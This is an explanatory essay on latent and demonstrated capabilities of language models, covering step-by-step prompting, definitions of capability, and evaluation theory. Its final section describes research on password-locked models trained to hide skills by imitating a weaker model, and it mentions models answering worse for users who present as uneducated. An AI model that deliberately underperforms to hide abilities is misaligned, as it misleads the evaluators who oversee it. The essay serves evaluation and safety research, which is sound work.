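# Latent and Demonstrated Capabilities: What Is Surprising When a Released AI Model Turns Out to Do More

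## How a released model comes to do more without being retrained

A latent capability of an AI model is a task the model would perform reliably under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone has found those conditions. A demonstrated capability is a task that somebody has watched it perform. Developers test a model before they release it, but months or years later users or researchers may find that the same model can do things the tests never showed. These discoveries matter for AI safety because an ability the tests missed might be dangerous. People disagree about whether to describe them as something new in the model or something newly learned about it.

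Most of the examples concern large language models, programs that continue a piece of text one fragment (a "token") at a time. A model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections between its simple processing units. During training, an algorithm runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors. The weights then stay the same until somebody trains the model again. A model whose architecture and weights are settled is a fixed model, even when people give it different text.

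### The step-by-step prompt

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic word problems to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The problems came from two standard collections, MultiArith (600 short questions that take several steps) and GSM8K (1,319 longer ones). In a typical question, Kaleb buys 14 boxes of candy with 6 pieces in each and gives away 5 boxes. The model has to work out how many pieces he has left.

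In the control condition, the researchers put "The answer (arabic numerals) is" after each question, and the model completed the sentence correctly for 17.7% of MultiArith questions and 10.4% of GSM8K questions. In the other condition, they put "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model wrote out some working (for example, 14 boxes make 84 pieces and 5 boxes make 30, which leaves 54). They then fed the question and the working back to the model, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it produced as its answer. With the same weights, accuracy rose to 78.7% on MultiArith and 40.7% on GSM8K.

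The researchers checked whether a badly worded control had produced some of this gap. With a plain "The answer is" in both conditions, scores still rose from 22.7% to 79.3% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 40.5% on GSM8K, so the arithmetic result hardly depends on that wording. The wording mattered more on a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up. Accuracy there rose from 12.8% to 91.4%, but 12.8% is far below what guessing yes or no would score. With the plain wording the baseline was already 53.8%, so more than half of the apparent gain came from a poor control.

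The wording of the added sentence mattered a good deal. With five similar sentences, such as "Let's think about this logically", the model scored between 70.3% and 77.3% on MultiArith, but with "Let's think" alone it scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." left the model at 18.8%, and a remark about a good restaurant nearby left it at 17.5%. The original sentence did not improve results on multiple-choice questions of common sense, and with it text-curie-001, a smaller model from the same family, fell from 4.3% to 3.3% on MultiArith.

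The technique was older than the paper. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* dates it to July 2020, soon after GPT-3 came out, and credits early users of OpenAI's programming interface and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. The model failed at most simple multiplication, but users could get it through a problem by writing a dialogue with a fictional character who solved it step by step. In *The Atlantic* in April 2026, the journalist Reisner credited gamers from the message board 4chan with the invention. Academic groups later rediscovered the method. Matuschak's *Chain-of-thought reasoning* counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the paper that made the technique widely known. The later paper used worked examples instead of a bare instruction.

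Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to produce such steps automatically, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts, so current reasoning models work in steps by default. (OpenAI's Astra also uses a technique named "recurrent depth", which lets it operate outside that written sequence, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).)

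Written steps improve accuracy, but why they do so is less settled. Gwern proposes a toy model in which a problem takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any error spoils the result, so the final answer is right with probability *p*ⁿ. For five steps, *p* = 0.90 gives 59% and *p* = 0.99 gives 95%, so a modest gain per step becomes a large one overall. Writing the steps down makes each one easier. It also gives the model a working memory, since GPT-3 has no internal state to carry intermediate results and must reuse its own output. Gwern speculates that because people seldom show their working in ordinary text, a model trained to imitate that text answers immediately unless the prompt steers it to do otherwise. Quanta Magazine reports one rival account, from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, that the extra text works more like mumbling to jog one's memory. It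 also cites a 2024 paper in which strings of dots could do the job of readable steps. The gain in accuracy holds under either account, but higher scores alone don't show that the model had been able to *reason* all along.

### What changes the weights and what does not

Step-by-step prompting is one of several ways to get more out of a model after its main training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divides these into fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes its weights, and inference methods, which apply only when somebody uses the model and leave its weights unchanged.

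| Term | What it means | Does it alter the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting the weights on a very large body of data | Yes; it produces them |
| Fine-tuning | Further training, on chosen examples or with rewards for good outputs | Yes |
| Prompt | The text a person or program gives the model to continue | No |
| Sampling | The rule for picking each token from the probabilities the model computes, and the number of answers drawn | No |
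| Tool use | Connecting the model to a calculator, a browser or another program that returns its results as text | No, unless someone also fine-tunes the model to use the tool |
| Scaffold | Software around the model that feeds it prompts, stores its notes, calls tools and chains its outputs | No |
| Evaluation before release | Running the model on test tasks and scoring what it does | No |

Even the Kojima experiment used a scaffold and a sampling rule as well as a prompt. The scaffold was very small, a script that fed the working back to the model and picked out a number. The sampling rule was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives the same output every time. Changing the sampling rule can matter as much as changing the prompt. With Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, the step-by-step sentence raised the MultiArith score from 25.5% to 66.1%.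 When the researchers randomly sampled 40 answers to each question and took the majority answer, the score rose to 89.0%.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Fine-tuning can also do things that a change of scaffold may not. *SIA* (2026) describes an experiment on a system that revises both its own scaffold and its own weights. Weight updates led the model to design patterns for graphics-chip code that the original model "never produced regardless of scaffold quality". The experiment tried only some scaffolds, and a better one might have succeeded. Still, the result is a reason to treat a fine-tuned model as a different fixed model until someone shows otherwise.

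A product's name is not a reliable sign of whether the underlying model has changed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Companies keep revising such systems after release, often by further fine-tuning. If a chatbot does something in June that it could not do in January, its weights may have changed, in which case it is not an example of a fixed model doing more.

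Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, sampling, scaffolds or light fine-tuning. Every evaluation involves some elicitation, so its score describes the model together with the methods the testers used. An evaluator in 2020 who asked GPT-3 to multiply numbers and got wrong answers had measured only how well it multiplied when asked directly. In *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, Matuschak quotes Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, on how much its developers missed. They learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could build websites in JavaScript. Amodei said, "You have to deploy it to a million people" before some of its abilities come to light.

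### The thesis, and two doubts about it

Under greedy decoding a fixed model is a function in the mathematical sense: the same text in gives the same text out. The function that returns 54 for Kaleb's candy, once the prompt contains five extra words, was complete on the day OpenAI finished training text-davinci-002. Anyone who had typed those words that afternoon would have scored 78.7% on MultiArith. Nothing happened to the model between the low score and the high one. So the thesis, at its strongest, is that the model was the same before and after, and that what changed was what people knew about it. To write that the model "developed" the ability after release, or that the ability "emerged" then, puts the event in the wrong place. (Researchers did class step-by-step prompting as "emergent" in 2022, as in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), but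 they were comparing small models with large ones.)

Two details of the experiment favor this reading. The added sentence contains no arithmetic and nothing about boxes or candy, so it is unlikely to have supplied the skill. The same sentence also did not help text-curie-001. If the sentence had supplied the skill, it should have helped that small model too.

While experimenting with GPT-3 in 2020, Gwern had stated the principle behind the thesis, that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Gwern wrote, "The question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works." Gwern compares a failed test of GPT-3 to an IQ test given to a child who dislikes the examiner. The child can easily fail on purpose but is unlikely to ace the test by accident, so a low score may reveal little about the child. If that is right, an evaluation before release can show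 that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Matuschak concludes that reliable evaluation before public release may be impossible.

The first doubt is that "the model could do it all along" may be either empty or false. It may be empty if "any prompt" is allowed, because a prompt can contain the answer, and a model that can copy text "could" then solve every problem whose solution somebody pastes in. Few people would count that, but many prompts give more help than a bare instruction and less than a pasted answer. Kojima and colleagues measured the largest original GPT-3, the 2020 model without the later instruction training, at 3.3% on MultiArith with a plain question, 19.0% with the step-by-step sentence and 44.3% with eight worked examples. It is not obvious which of these scores shows what GPT-3 could do all along, or whether 44.3% is enough to say that it "could do" the task.

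The forum post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes a person getting GPT-3 to sum a list by splitting the job into parts, correcting mistakes along the way, and running two instances of the model, one to find the next number and one to keep the total. A reader replied that the most impressive demonstrations would tend to be the ones where the human's share of the work was hardest to see.

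The claim may also be false as it stands, if the capability should not be attributed to the weights. Despite the confident remark about prompts, Gwern also wrote that GPT-3's weights are "merely" a kind of compiler. On this view, the real model is the set of temporary numbers that the network computes while it reads a particular prompt, and a long prompt is rather like training. If so, whatever solved the arithmetic did not exist until somebody wrote the prompt. A defender can answer that the weights could always have produced it under the right conditions, which seems correct. But the defender must then say which conditions count.

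The second doubt is about the word "knew". The weights never changed, but new techniques change the world as well as our knowledge of it. Quanta Magazine calls step-by-step prompting "half-discovered, half-devised", and the devised share grows as the techniques become more elaborate. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a program that searched for better instructions by computing which wording made correct worked solutions most probable. The program found a longer sentence, ending "to be sure we have the right answer", that raised the same two scores again, to 82.0% and 43.0%. Someone had to build that program and run it. Similarly, a majority vote over 40 answers takes many times the computation of a single answer, and a model that looks things up in a browser has to be given one.

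Techniques also spread. Once a prompt is public, anyone with access to the model can use it, and Davidson and colleagues expect a wide range of actors to be able to enhance the leading models after release. A person asking in 2023 what harm GPT-3 could do had more information than a person asking in 2021, and was also in a different situation, because other people now had the prompts and the software. A defender of the thesis can reply that a technique is itself knowledge, so its invention is one more change in what people know. That reply is persuasive for a five-word prompt that anyone could have typed on the day of release, but much less so for a large scaffold that calls on tools nobody had built by then.

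## What it means for a model to have a capability it has not shown

Whether text-davinci-002 could solve word problems before somebody found the right sentence to prompt it with depends on what "could" means. A usable definition has to be looser than "did", because without that sentence the model mostly didn't solve them. It also has to be stricter than "would print the right answers given some prompt", because any model that can copy text would pass that test if the prompt contained the answers. Linguists and philosophers were looking for a definition of this kind for people long before there were language models.

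### Competence and performance

Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it in practice. People abandon sentences halfway and lose track of what they were saying, so a recording of ordinary talk is a poor guide to the rules they know. One of Chomsky's example sentences begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Most readers stumble over it, but it breaks no rule of English. It means that the students recognized a boy, and the boy pointed out a man. Chomsky attributes the difficulty to limited memory and calls such sentences grammatical but hardly acceptable, where "acceptable" means that a listener understands the sentence at once, without pencil and paper.

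Chomsky used "competence" to mean a system of rules in the speaker's mind. He denied that linguistics could be about dispositions to respond, which were only evidence for the rules. A model that would answer correctly if someone prompted it well has a disposition, but this leaves open what rules, if any, the network follows. Step-by-step prompting may resemble giving a person pencil and paper, but the resemblance doesn't show that the model has competence in Chomsky's sense.

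The psychologist Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines using examples from infants and chimpanzees. Babies drop their favorite toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. But when researchers staged puppet shows for them, they stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along and dropped the toys because of poor motor control. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Since he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it was safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

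Saying that a machine "knows" something can draw the objection that this treats the machine as a person. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid the word. They define performance as how closely a system's behavior meets some standard of success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student who cheats can perform well without being competent, and a competent student who panics can perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models look for good performance without competence but overlook competence hidden by poor performance.

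Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factor" for anything that, like panic, keeps a system from showing an ability it has. One kind is an extra demand in the test itself. To test whether a model is sensitive to English grammar, a researcher can ask it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or can check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that comparing the probabilities directly often gave better results, apparently because answering questions *about* sentences is a separate skill. Another auxiliary factor is a shortage of computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal step as many times as the user likes before it produces a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger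 jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions it favored "jars", and after more it favored "glow sticks", although its weights and the text were the same.

People disagree about which factors are auxiliary. Language models do well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but Lewis and Mitchell found that they do worse when the alphabet is shuffled, and inferred that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which models do badly without tools, and attributed the failure to counting. The reply succeeds only if counting is not part of the ability in question. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the cause of the failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. That is a sensible test, but applying it usually requires looking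 inside the network.

The weak point in their definition is the phrase "ideal conditions." Chomsky meant something fairly clear by it, a speaker with no limits on memory or attention. The phrase is less clear for a language model, because even a prompt that contains the answers would count as close to ideal.

### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) restricts which prompts can be used to show that a model has a capability. In the paper's terms, a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that "doesn't itself effectively provide the capability in question". In the paper's example of translating single French words into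 English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

A capability is *hidden* from someone if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but that person doesn't know the prompt. The same capability can therefore be hidden from one person and not from another. GPT-3's ability to build websites, for example, was hidden from its developers until they read a tweet by a user who had already found it. The word "hidden" does not imply that anyone concealed the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues, however, did conceal capabilities deliberately, training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, so that they would have cases where they knew what was hidden.

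Gwern's point about sampling also applies to these definitions, though they limit what counts as a prompt. If one allowed prompt elicits a capability, that shows the model has it, but however many prompts fail, the model could still have it.

Greenblatt and colleagues call their definition informal, and most of the imprecision is in the word "reasonable". A dictionary in the prompt plainly supplies the translations. The eight worked examples that helped the original GPT-3 with arithmetic problems are harder to classify. They contain none of the answers to the test questions, but they show the model how to set out a solution, so they may well teach it something. The definition also covers only prompts. If a model could do a task after a little fine-tuning but no prompt would get it to do so, it does not have the capability under this definition. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this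 leaves out what people with access to the weights could do.

### Why "some conditions exist" admits too much

Philosophers of AI have worked out a more exact version, which starts by separating the parts of a test. A *query* is one instance of the task. If the task is adding two-digit numbers, the pair (23, 34) is a query, and the success condition is that the output equals 57. The *background conditions* are everything else needed to get an answer: the template that turns the pair into text, such as "What is 23 + 34?", the rule that cuts the text into tokens, the sampling rule and any surrounding software. The model itself, which stayed fixed in the earlier experiments, is only the function that its weights compute, from a list of tokens to a score for each possible next token. Its boundary is partly a convention, and anything that stays the same in every test may as well count as part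 of the model.

A definition of capability has to require reliable success across a range of queries. If a single success on one query were enough, even a model that answers at random would qualify. Suppose an imaginary model called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token at random, with all tokens equally likely. If there are 50,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, UNIFORM answers 23 + 34 correctly once in 50,000 tries. It produces any particular ten-token sentence about once in 10⁴⁷ tries. Since it has some chance of printing any text, it would count as able to write every proof and every program that fits in its output, yet nobody would call it capable of much.

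It also has to say under which conditions. If one particular prompt were built into the definition, text-davinci-002 would be able to solve word problems according to one evaluator and unable according to another, and a change of prompt would count as a change of ability. The usual solution is to let the conditions vary:

> A model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across queries for that task.

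This is called the orthodox analysis because it follows a standard account of "can" in the philosophy of language. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, calls the corresponding view about people "possibilism": to have an ability is for something to be possible in a suitably restricted sense. Many machine-learning researchers seem to assume something like it, and Gwern's question of "whether any prompt works" fits it well.

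The orthodox analysis is too permissive because it places no restriction on "some set of conditions." Suppose a user types, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model prints 57, which is correct, without adding anything. This single success is not a counterexample, because the analysis requires reliability over many queries. But a template is a rule for turning queries into text, and the rule can do the addition itself. Given 41 and 12, it could put "Whatever I ask, output 53" before the question. A model that can only copy would then answer every addition question correctly, and the orthodox analysis would imply that it can add.

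The sampling rule also means that UNIFORM again counts as able to add. Suppose the procedure draws 150,000 one-token answers from UNIFORM and keeps any that a calculator confirms. If every number has its own token, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The procedure reliably produces correct sums, but the calculator does the addition.

A model can score well on a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues found that a few crude rules could largely explain the score, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which these rules give wrong answers, BERT did much worse. A model can also score well because it has memorized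 the test questions. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model that looked up sums in a giant stored table would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a sum missing from the table. They would count a model with a general method as competent even if no human adds that way.

### The conditional analysis

All these cases have something in common: the output is correct, but the model was doing something other than the task. The *conditional analysis of model abilities* builds this into the definition. Its ancestor is a theory that the philosopher G. E. Moore put forward in 1912 in a discussion of free will, that a person can do something if the person would do it on choosing to. Language models may not choose anything, so the version for models puts an explanation where the choice was:

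A model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions under which, across queries, its output reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task.

As shorthand, one can say that the model succeeds when it "tries", without implying intention. In practice, this means testing whether the output changes when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same when the input changes in ways that don't.

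Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt starts with "Whatever I ask, output 57", replacing 23 with 24 leaves the answer at 57, which shows that the model was not adding. If the instruction were instead to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model might still answer 57, but replacing the plus sign with "plus" could easily change the answer to 52. Copying is harder to detect when a template computes the sum and puts it in the prompt, because changing the query also changes the planted answer, and the model would seem to be adding. The tester has to suspect copying and change the question without changing the planted number, so that copying and adding give different results.

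An evaluator who follows this analysis runs many queries under several sets of conditions, throws out the outputs that were not attempts, and checks how often the rest succeed. If the attempts succeed reliably under at least one set of conditions, the model has the ability. Success would be weak evidence if most outputs were thrown out, for example if only three of a hundred queries produced attempts, even if all three were right.

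Separating attempts from other outputs also helps distinguish similar low scores that have different causes. GPT-3's wrong answers to multiplication problems were, as far as one can tell, failed attempts, whereas a chatbot that declines to write an insult hasn't attempted one. Fine-tuning a model to be harmless seems mostly to affect how often it attempts harmful tasks, since the right prompt or a little more training often brings the behavior back. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt instead raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Worked examples may make attempts both more frequent and more likely to succeed, because they also indicate which task the model is supposed to do.

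The test has limits. In translation, nearly any change to the input changes the correct output, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. Rewording a question guards against memorized answers, but nobody can say how much rewording is enough. Two methods that give the same output on every input pass or fail together, so no test of this kind can distinguish "real" understanding from a perfect imitation of it.

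A more serious objection concerns models that never try. Suppose harmlessness training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, since it has kept its vocabulary and grammar. The conditional analysis then counts the model as able to produce hate speech, though most people would say that the training had removed the ability. The philosopher Keith Lehrer raised the same objection in 1968 to the conditional analysis of human abilities. Somebody with a pathological aversion to red candy would take a piece if they tried to, but they can't try, so it seems wrong to say that they can take one. A simpler case is a program that answers every input with the same apology. It never attempts anything, so no output counts against the conditional, and on a strict logical reading of "if" the analysis implies that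 the program can do every task.

Defenders can add a requirement that the attempt be "practically available" to the model, and measure availability by the total probability of the outputs that would count as an attempt. This rules out the apologizing program. But UNIFORM gives every output some probability, so defenders also need to say how much is enough. Critics of the theory about people similarly object that the repair requires an account of when a person *can* try, which relies on the word the theory was supposed to define.

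For the purpose of deciding what a released model could do, there is an easier way out. Require the conditions to produce the attempt as well as the success. A model that does the task only after a password then has the capability, because the password makes it try. A model that no admissible procedure could bring to try lacks it. (Somebody might give it back by changing the weights, but that would be a different fixed model.)

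### Whether capability belongs to the model at all

Both analyses assume that a capability is a property of the model and that background conditions only reveal it. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) reject this in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. They study offensive capability and hold that it is a property of the model, the scaffold and the evaluation protocol together, writing that "capability is elicited, not intrinsic".

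One experiment tested a small language model with 1.2 billion parameters on a program of about 550 lines containing nine planted security flaws. A full pipeline, which combined the model with hand-written pattern detectors, prepared test inputs and a tool that detects crashes, found all nine. Conventional tools accounted for seven of these finds, and the only find credited to the model's own citation of a flawed line duplicated one that another component had already made. The researchers then turned off the hand-written detectors and prepared inputs, keeping the same model and program. The model cited two of the nine flawed lines as suspicious, and none of the inputs it wrote triggered a flaw.

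Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the pipeline against these same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other programs. They also acknowledge that they did not try a larger model. They base their argument on the difference between finding nine flaws and finding none, and on similar results elsewhere. On a benchmark of 89 computer tasks, the same model passed between 20% and 80%, depending on which publicly ranked scaffold it ran in.

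The experiment is a good argument against the orthodox analysis. The small model "reliably succeeds" at finding these flaws under some conditions, namely with the full pipeline, so the analysis implies that it had the ability all along. That conclusion is plainly wrong, and anyone who defends the thesis that a released model could do more from the start should want a definition that avoids it.

The thesis can still be true. Sugar dissolves in water but hardly at all in oil, so whether it dissolves depends on both the sugar and the liquid. Yet sugar in a dry jar is soluble in water, and was before anyone had tried dissolving it. Similarly, whether a model does a task depends on the model, the task and the procedure used. Once the weights are fixed, the model either can or can't do the task under a given procedure, whether or not anyone has run the procedure. Before anyone tried adding the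 five words to the prompt, it was already true that text-davinci-002 would score 78.7% with them.

Riegler and colleagues also have to assume that a capability can exist apart from the protocol that measures it. They argue that a developer's evaluation gives only a lower bound, because somebody with a better scaffold may get more out of the model, and that the developer's figure may therefore guarantee less "than the model can actually do". If a capability existed only together with the protocol that measured it, the developer's figure would be exactly right for that protocol, and it could not be a lower bound on some greater capability.

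There is no sharp line between procedures that show what a model can do and procedures that do the task for it, but some cases are clear. The five words given to text-davinci-002 contain no arithmetic, so the model did the arithmetic, whereas the hand-written detectors found the flaws themselves. A more determined critic could say that the sugar comparison hides a difficulty, because chemists name the solvent, while people who say "the model could do it all along" name no procedure. If there is no principled way to choose which procedures count, the critic could argue, there is no fact about what the model could do until somebody chooses. But the clear cases don't depend on exactly where the line is drawn. The relational view is therefore compatible with the thesis for text-davinci-002, though it rules out saying that a model "can" do something without naming the procedure.

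If a company puts a model behind a filter that blocks every harmful output, the model can still produce harmful outputs even though the product can't. Which of these facts matters depends on whether anyone can use the model without the filter.

### What theory a score assumes

Evaluators leave assumptions unstated as well as procedures. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a test score is evidence from which a capability is inferred, never a direct measurement of it. That inference needs a theory of what it means to be capable, and most evaluations use one without stating it.

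The commonest is classical test theory, which psychologists developed for people in the early twentieth century. It treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The errors average out to zero and are unrelated to θ. Anyone who reports a model's average accuracy as its ability is assuming this. In item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams, the chance of a right answer depends instead on the test-taker's ability, the question's difficulty, and how well the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones, so two models that both score 60% can differ in ability if they got different questions right. Other theories divide ability into separate skills. For example, working out 3 + 4 − 1 takes addition and subtraction, but a test-taker with both skills may still make a mistake, and one who lacks a skill may guess correctly.

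All of these treat mistakes as noise. Jo and Wilson object that a language model's mistakes are often systematic and shift with the wording of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding text. They propose adding a term for each:

φ = θ + *s*(wording) + *r*(settings) + *g*(context) + ε

Recovering θ from this requires an assumption about the added terms. For wording, the assumption is that its effects average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question. Capability is then a kind of average over phrasings.

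Latent capability is a different quantity, because it depends on the *best* procedure. In Kojima's results, text-davinci-002 scored 78.7% on MultiArith with one added sentence and less than 20% with several others, so an average over all the sentences would fall well short of the top score. Jo and Wilson say that no theory is strictly better than the others, and here the choice depends on the question. A company whose staff will phrase their requests differently should care about the average, while somebody worried about misuse should care about the maximum, because a person who wants to do harm will keep whichever prompt works.

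Some theories leave little room for latent capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. It sensibly warns against reading much into a single failure, which may come from an ambiguous question or from software that misread the answer. But the pattern appears when evaluators pool their observations, so it is hard to use this definition to describe a capability that nobody has observed. Two evaluators, one using this definition and the other using Greenblatt's, could agree about every output of text-davinci-002 and still disagree about whether it had the capability before anyone tried the step-by-step prompt.

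In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2026) raises a more basic doubt about the idea that a model "possesses" a capability. According to one school of measurement theory, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben finds this hard to defend for language models. Researchers have found mechanisms inside them for fairly narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but hardly any for something as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben prefers a 1955 account by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, in which a term like "reasoning" gets its meaning from a network of relations to other abilities, such as working memory, and to performance on particular tasks.

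The claim that text-davinci-002 would have solved most of the MultiArith problems, given the right prompt, is about its outputs and doesn't assume any hidden attribute. The claim that it could *reason* all along is broader, because people who hear it will also expect the model to plan, spot contradictions and handle other kinds of problems. The MultiArith experiment supports the first claim very well but the second only a little.

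### A working definition

The following definitions take these objections into account. An *elicitation procedure* is a specific way of getting outputs from a model, such as a prompt template with a sampling rule and a set of tools. It is *admissible* if it does not itself supply the capability being tested. A fixed model has a **latent capability** if some admissible procedure would get it to do the task reliably across a representative range of queries, whether or not anyone has found that procedure. To do the task, the model must give correct answers, and its outputs must respond to changes in the query as the perturbation test requires. The capability is **demonstrated** once somebody has observed the model do the task reliably.

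Let *S*(*M*, *E*, *T*) be the share of queries for task *T* that model *M* answers correctly by doing the task under procedure *E*. Let *A* be the set of admissible procedures, and *D* the set of those that people have tried so far. The model has the latent capability if *S* reaches some threshold *r* for at least one procedure in *A*, and the capability is demonstrated if *S* reaches *r* for at least one in *D*. *D* grows as people try new prompts, but *M* and *A* don't change. The *elicitation gap* is the highest *S* in *A* minus the highest *S* in *D*. If the plain question had been the best procedure anyone had tried on text-davinci-002, the gap on MultiArith would have been at least 64 percentage points, since a program later found a prompt that raised the score from 17.7% to 82.0%. The gap may have been larger, because nobody has tried every procedure in *A*.

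The definition makes a choice in requiring only one good procedure but success on most queries. Jaster thinks that having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of possible situations, and that theories requiring only one possible success go wrong partly because abilities come in degrees. That standard seems right for queries. If it also applied to prompts, most latent capabilities would not count as capabilities, because the prompts that bring them out can be a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

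Three things remain vague. One is how reliable the model has to be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) says a model has a capability for a problem when its probability of solving it within a given computing budget reaches a number δ. A much smaller number, ε, marks off the problems that are practically impossible for it. This separates dependable solving from lucky guesses, but somebody still has to choose δ. A 90% success rate might be too low for arithmetic homework, while one success in a hundred might be too many when the task is to write instructions that could kill people.

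Whether a model has a capability can also depend on cost. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. Whether it "can" solve the problem depends on whether anyone would pay for a hundred attempts and could recognize the right answer among them. If they need an expert to identify it, the expert may be supplying part of the capability.

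The vaguest part of the definition is which procedures are admissible. Telling the model to think in steps is admissible, but giving it a dictionary in a translation test is not. Eight worked examples fall somewhere in between, and fine-tuning and elaborate scaffolds are even harder to classify.

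## Evidence that models can do more than their testers have seen

When a better prompt raises a model's score, the increase doesn't show how much ability is still hidden, or whether the prompt supplied part of the skill. Researchers can avoid both problems by taking a model that has a skill, deliberately hiding that skill, and testing what brings it back.

### Skills hidden behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues did this with their password-locked models, partly because researchers knew of so few natural cases. (One case they cite is a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.)

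The researchers started from open models with about 7 billion parameters and trained each one to behave in two ways. When a problem had the password ("This problem is quite special, read it carefully!") at both ends, the model learned to give strong answers. Otherwise it learned to imitate a much weaker model, which in most tasks was Pythia-1B, with 1 billion parameters. The researchers added a different sentence, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", to most of the problems without the password, so the model had to learn to ignore wrong passwords.

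The four main tasks were writing code (3,837 problems), solving math problems (12,500), explaining what is wrong with a faulty program (3,726), and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (15,439). The researchers then tried to get the strong answers back without the password, mainly by fine-tuning the locked model many times over on the same few good answers. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter is less informative than a full solution and easier to memorize.

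One solved problem seems unlikely to teach a model to solve thousands of others, so the fine-tuning must mostly have drawn out abilities the model already had. On two of the four tasks, even fine-tuning on the weak model's answers raised the score slightly. The researchers treat this as a flaw in the locking, but it also suggests that the ability was already present, since a weaker model's answers are unlikely to teach new skills. Fine-tuning on examples from one area of math also unlocked the other areas, and fine-tuning on code unlocked math, even in models that had a different password for each.

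Fine-tuning did not always recover full performance, and on the code critiques the model still scored well below its score with the password. This is probably because the strong critiques came from a model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs) and were better than the reference critiques the researchers used as examples. Fine-tuning on the strong model's own critiques instead closed most of the gap.

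Poor examples were a more serious problem. When the locked models were trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, they did better than Llama-7B but often scored far lower than they did with the password, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a safety evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic tested for dangerous skills by fine-tuning on examples from an earlier Claude. If the earlier model was bad at the task, a low score after such training is weak evidence that Claude 3 couldn't do it.

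Evaluators who have no good examples but can tell right answers from wrong ones can reward the model for right answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. It worked less well on math when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which solves so few of the problems that there were hardly any right answers to reward.

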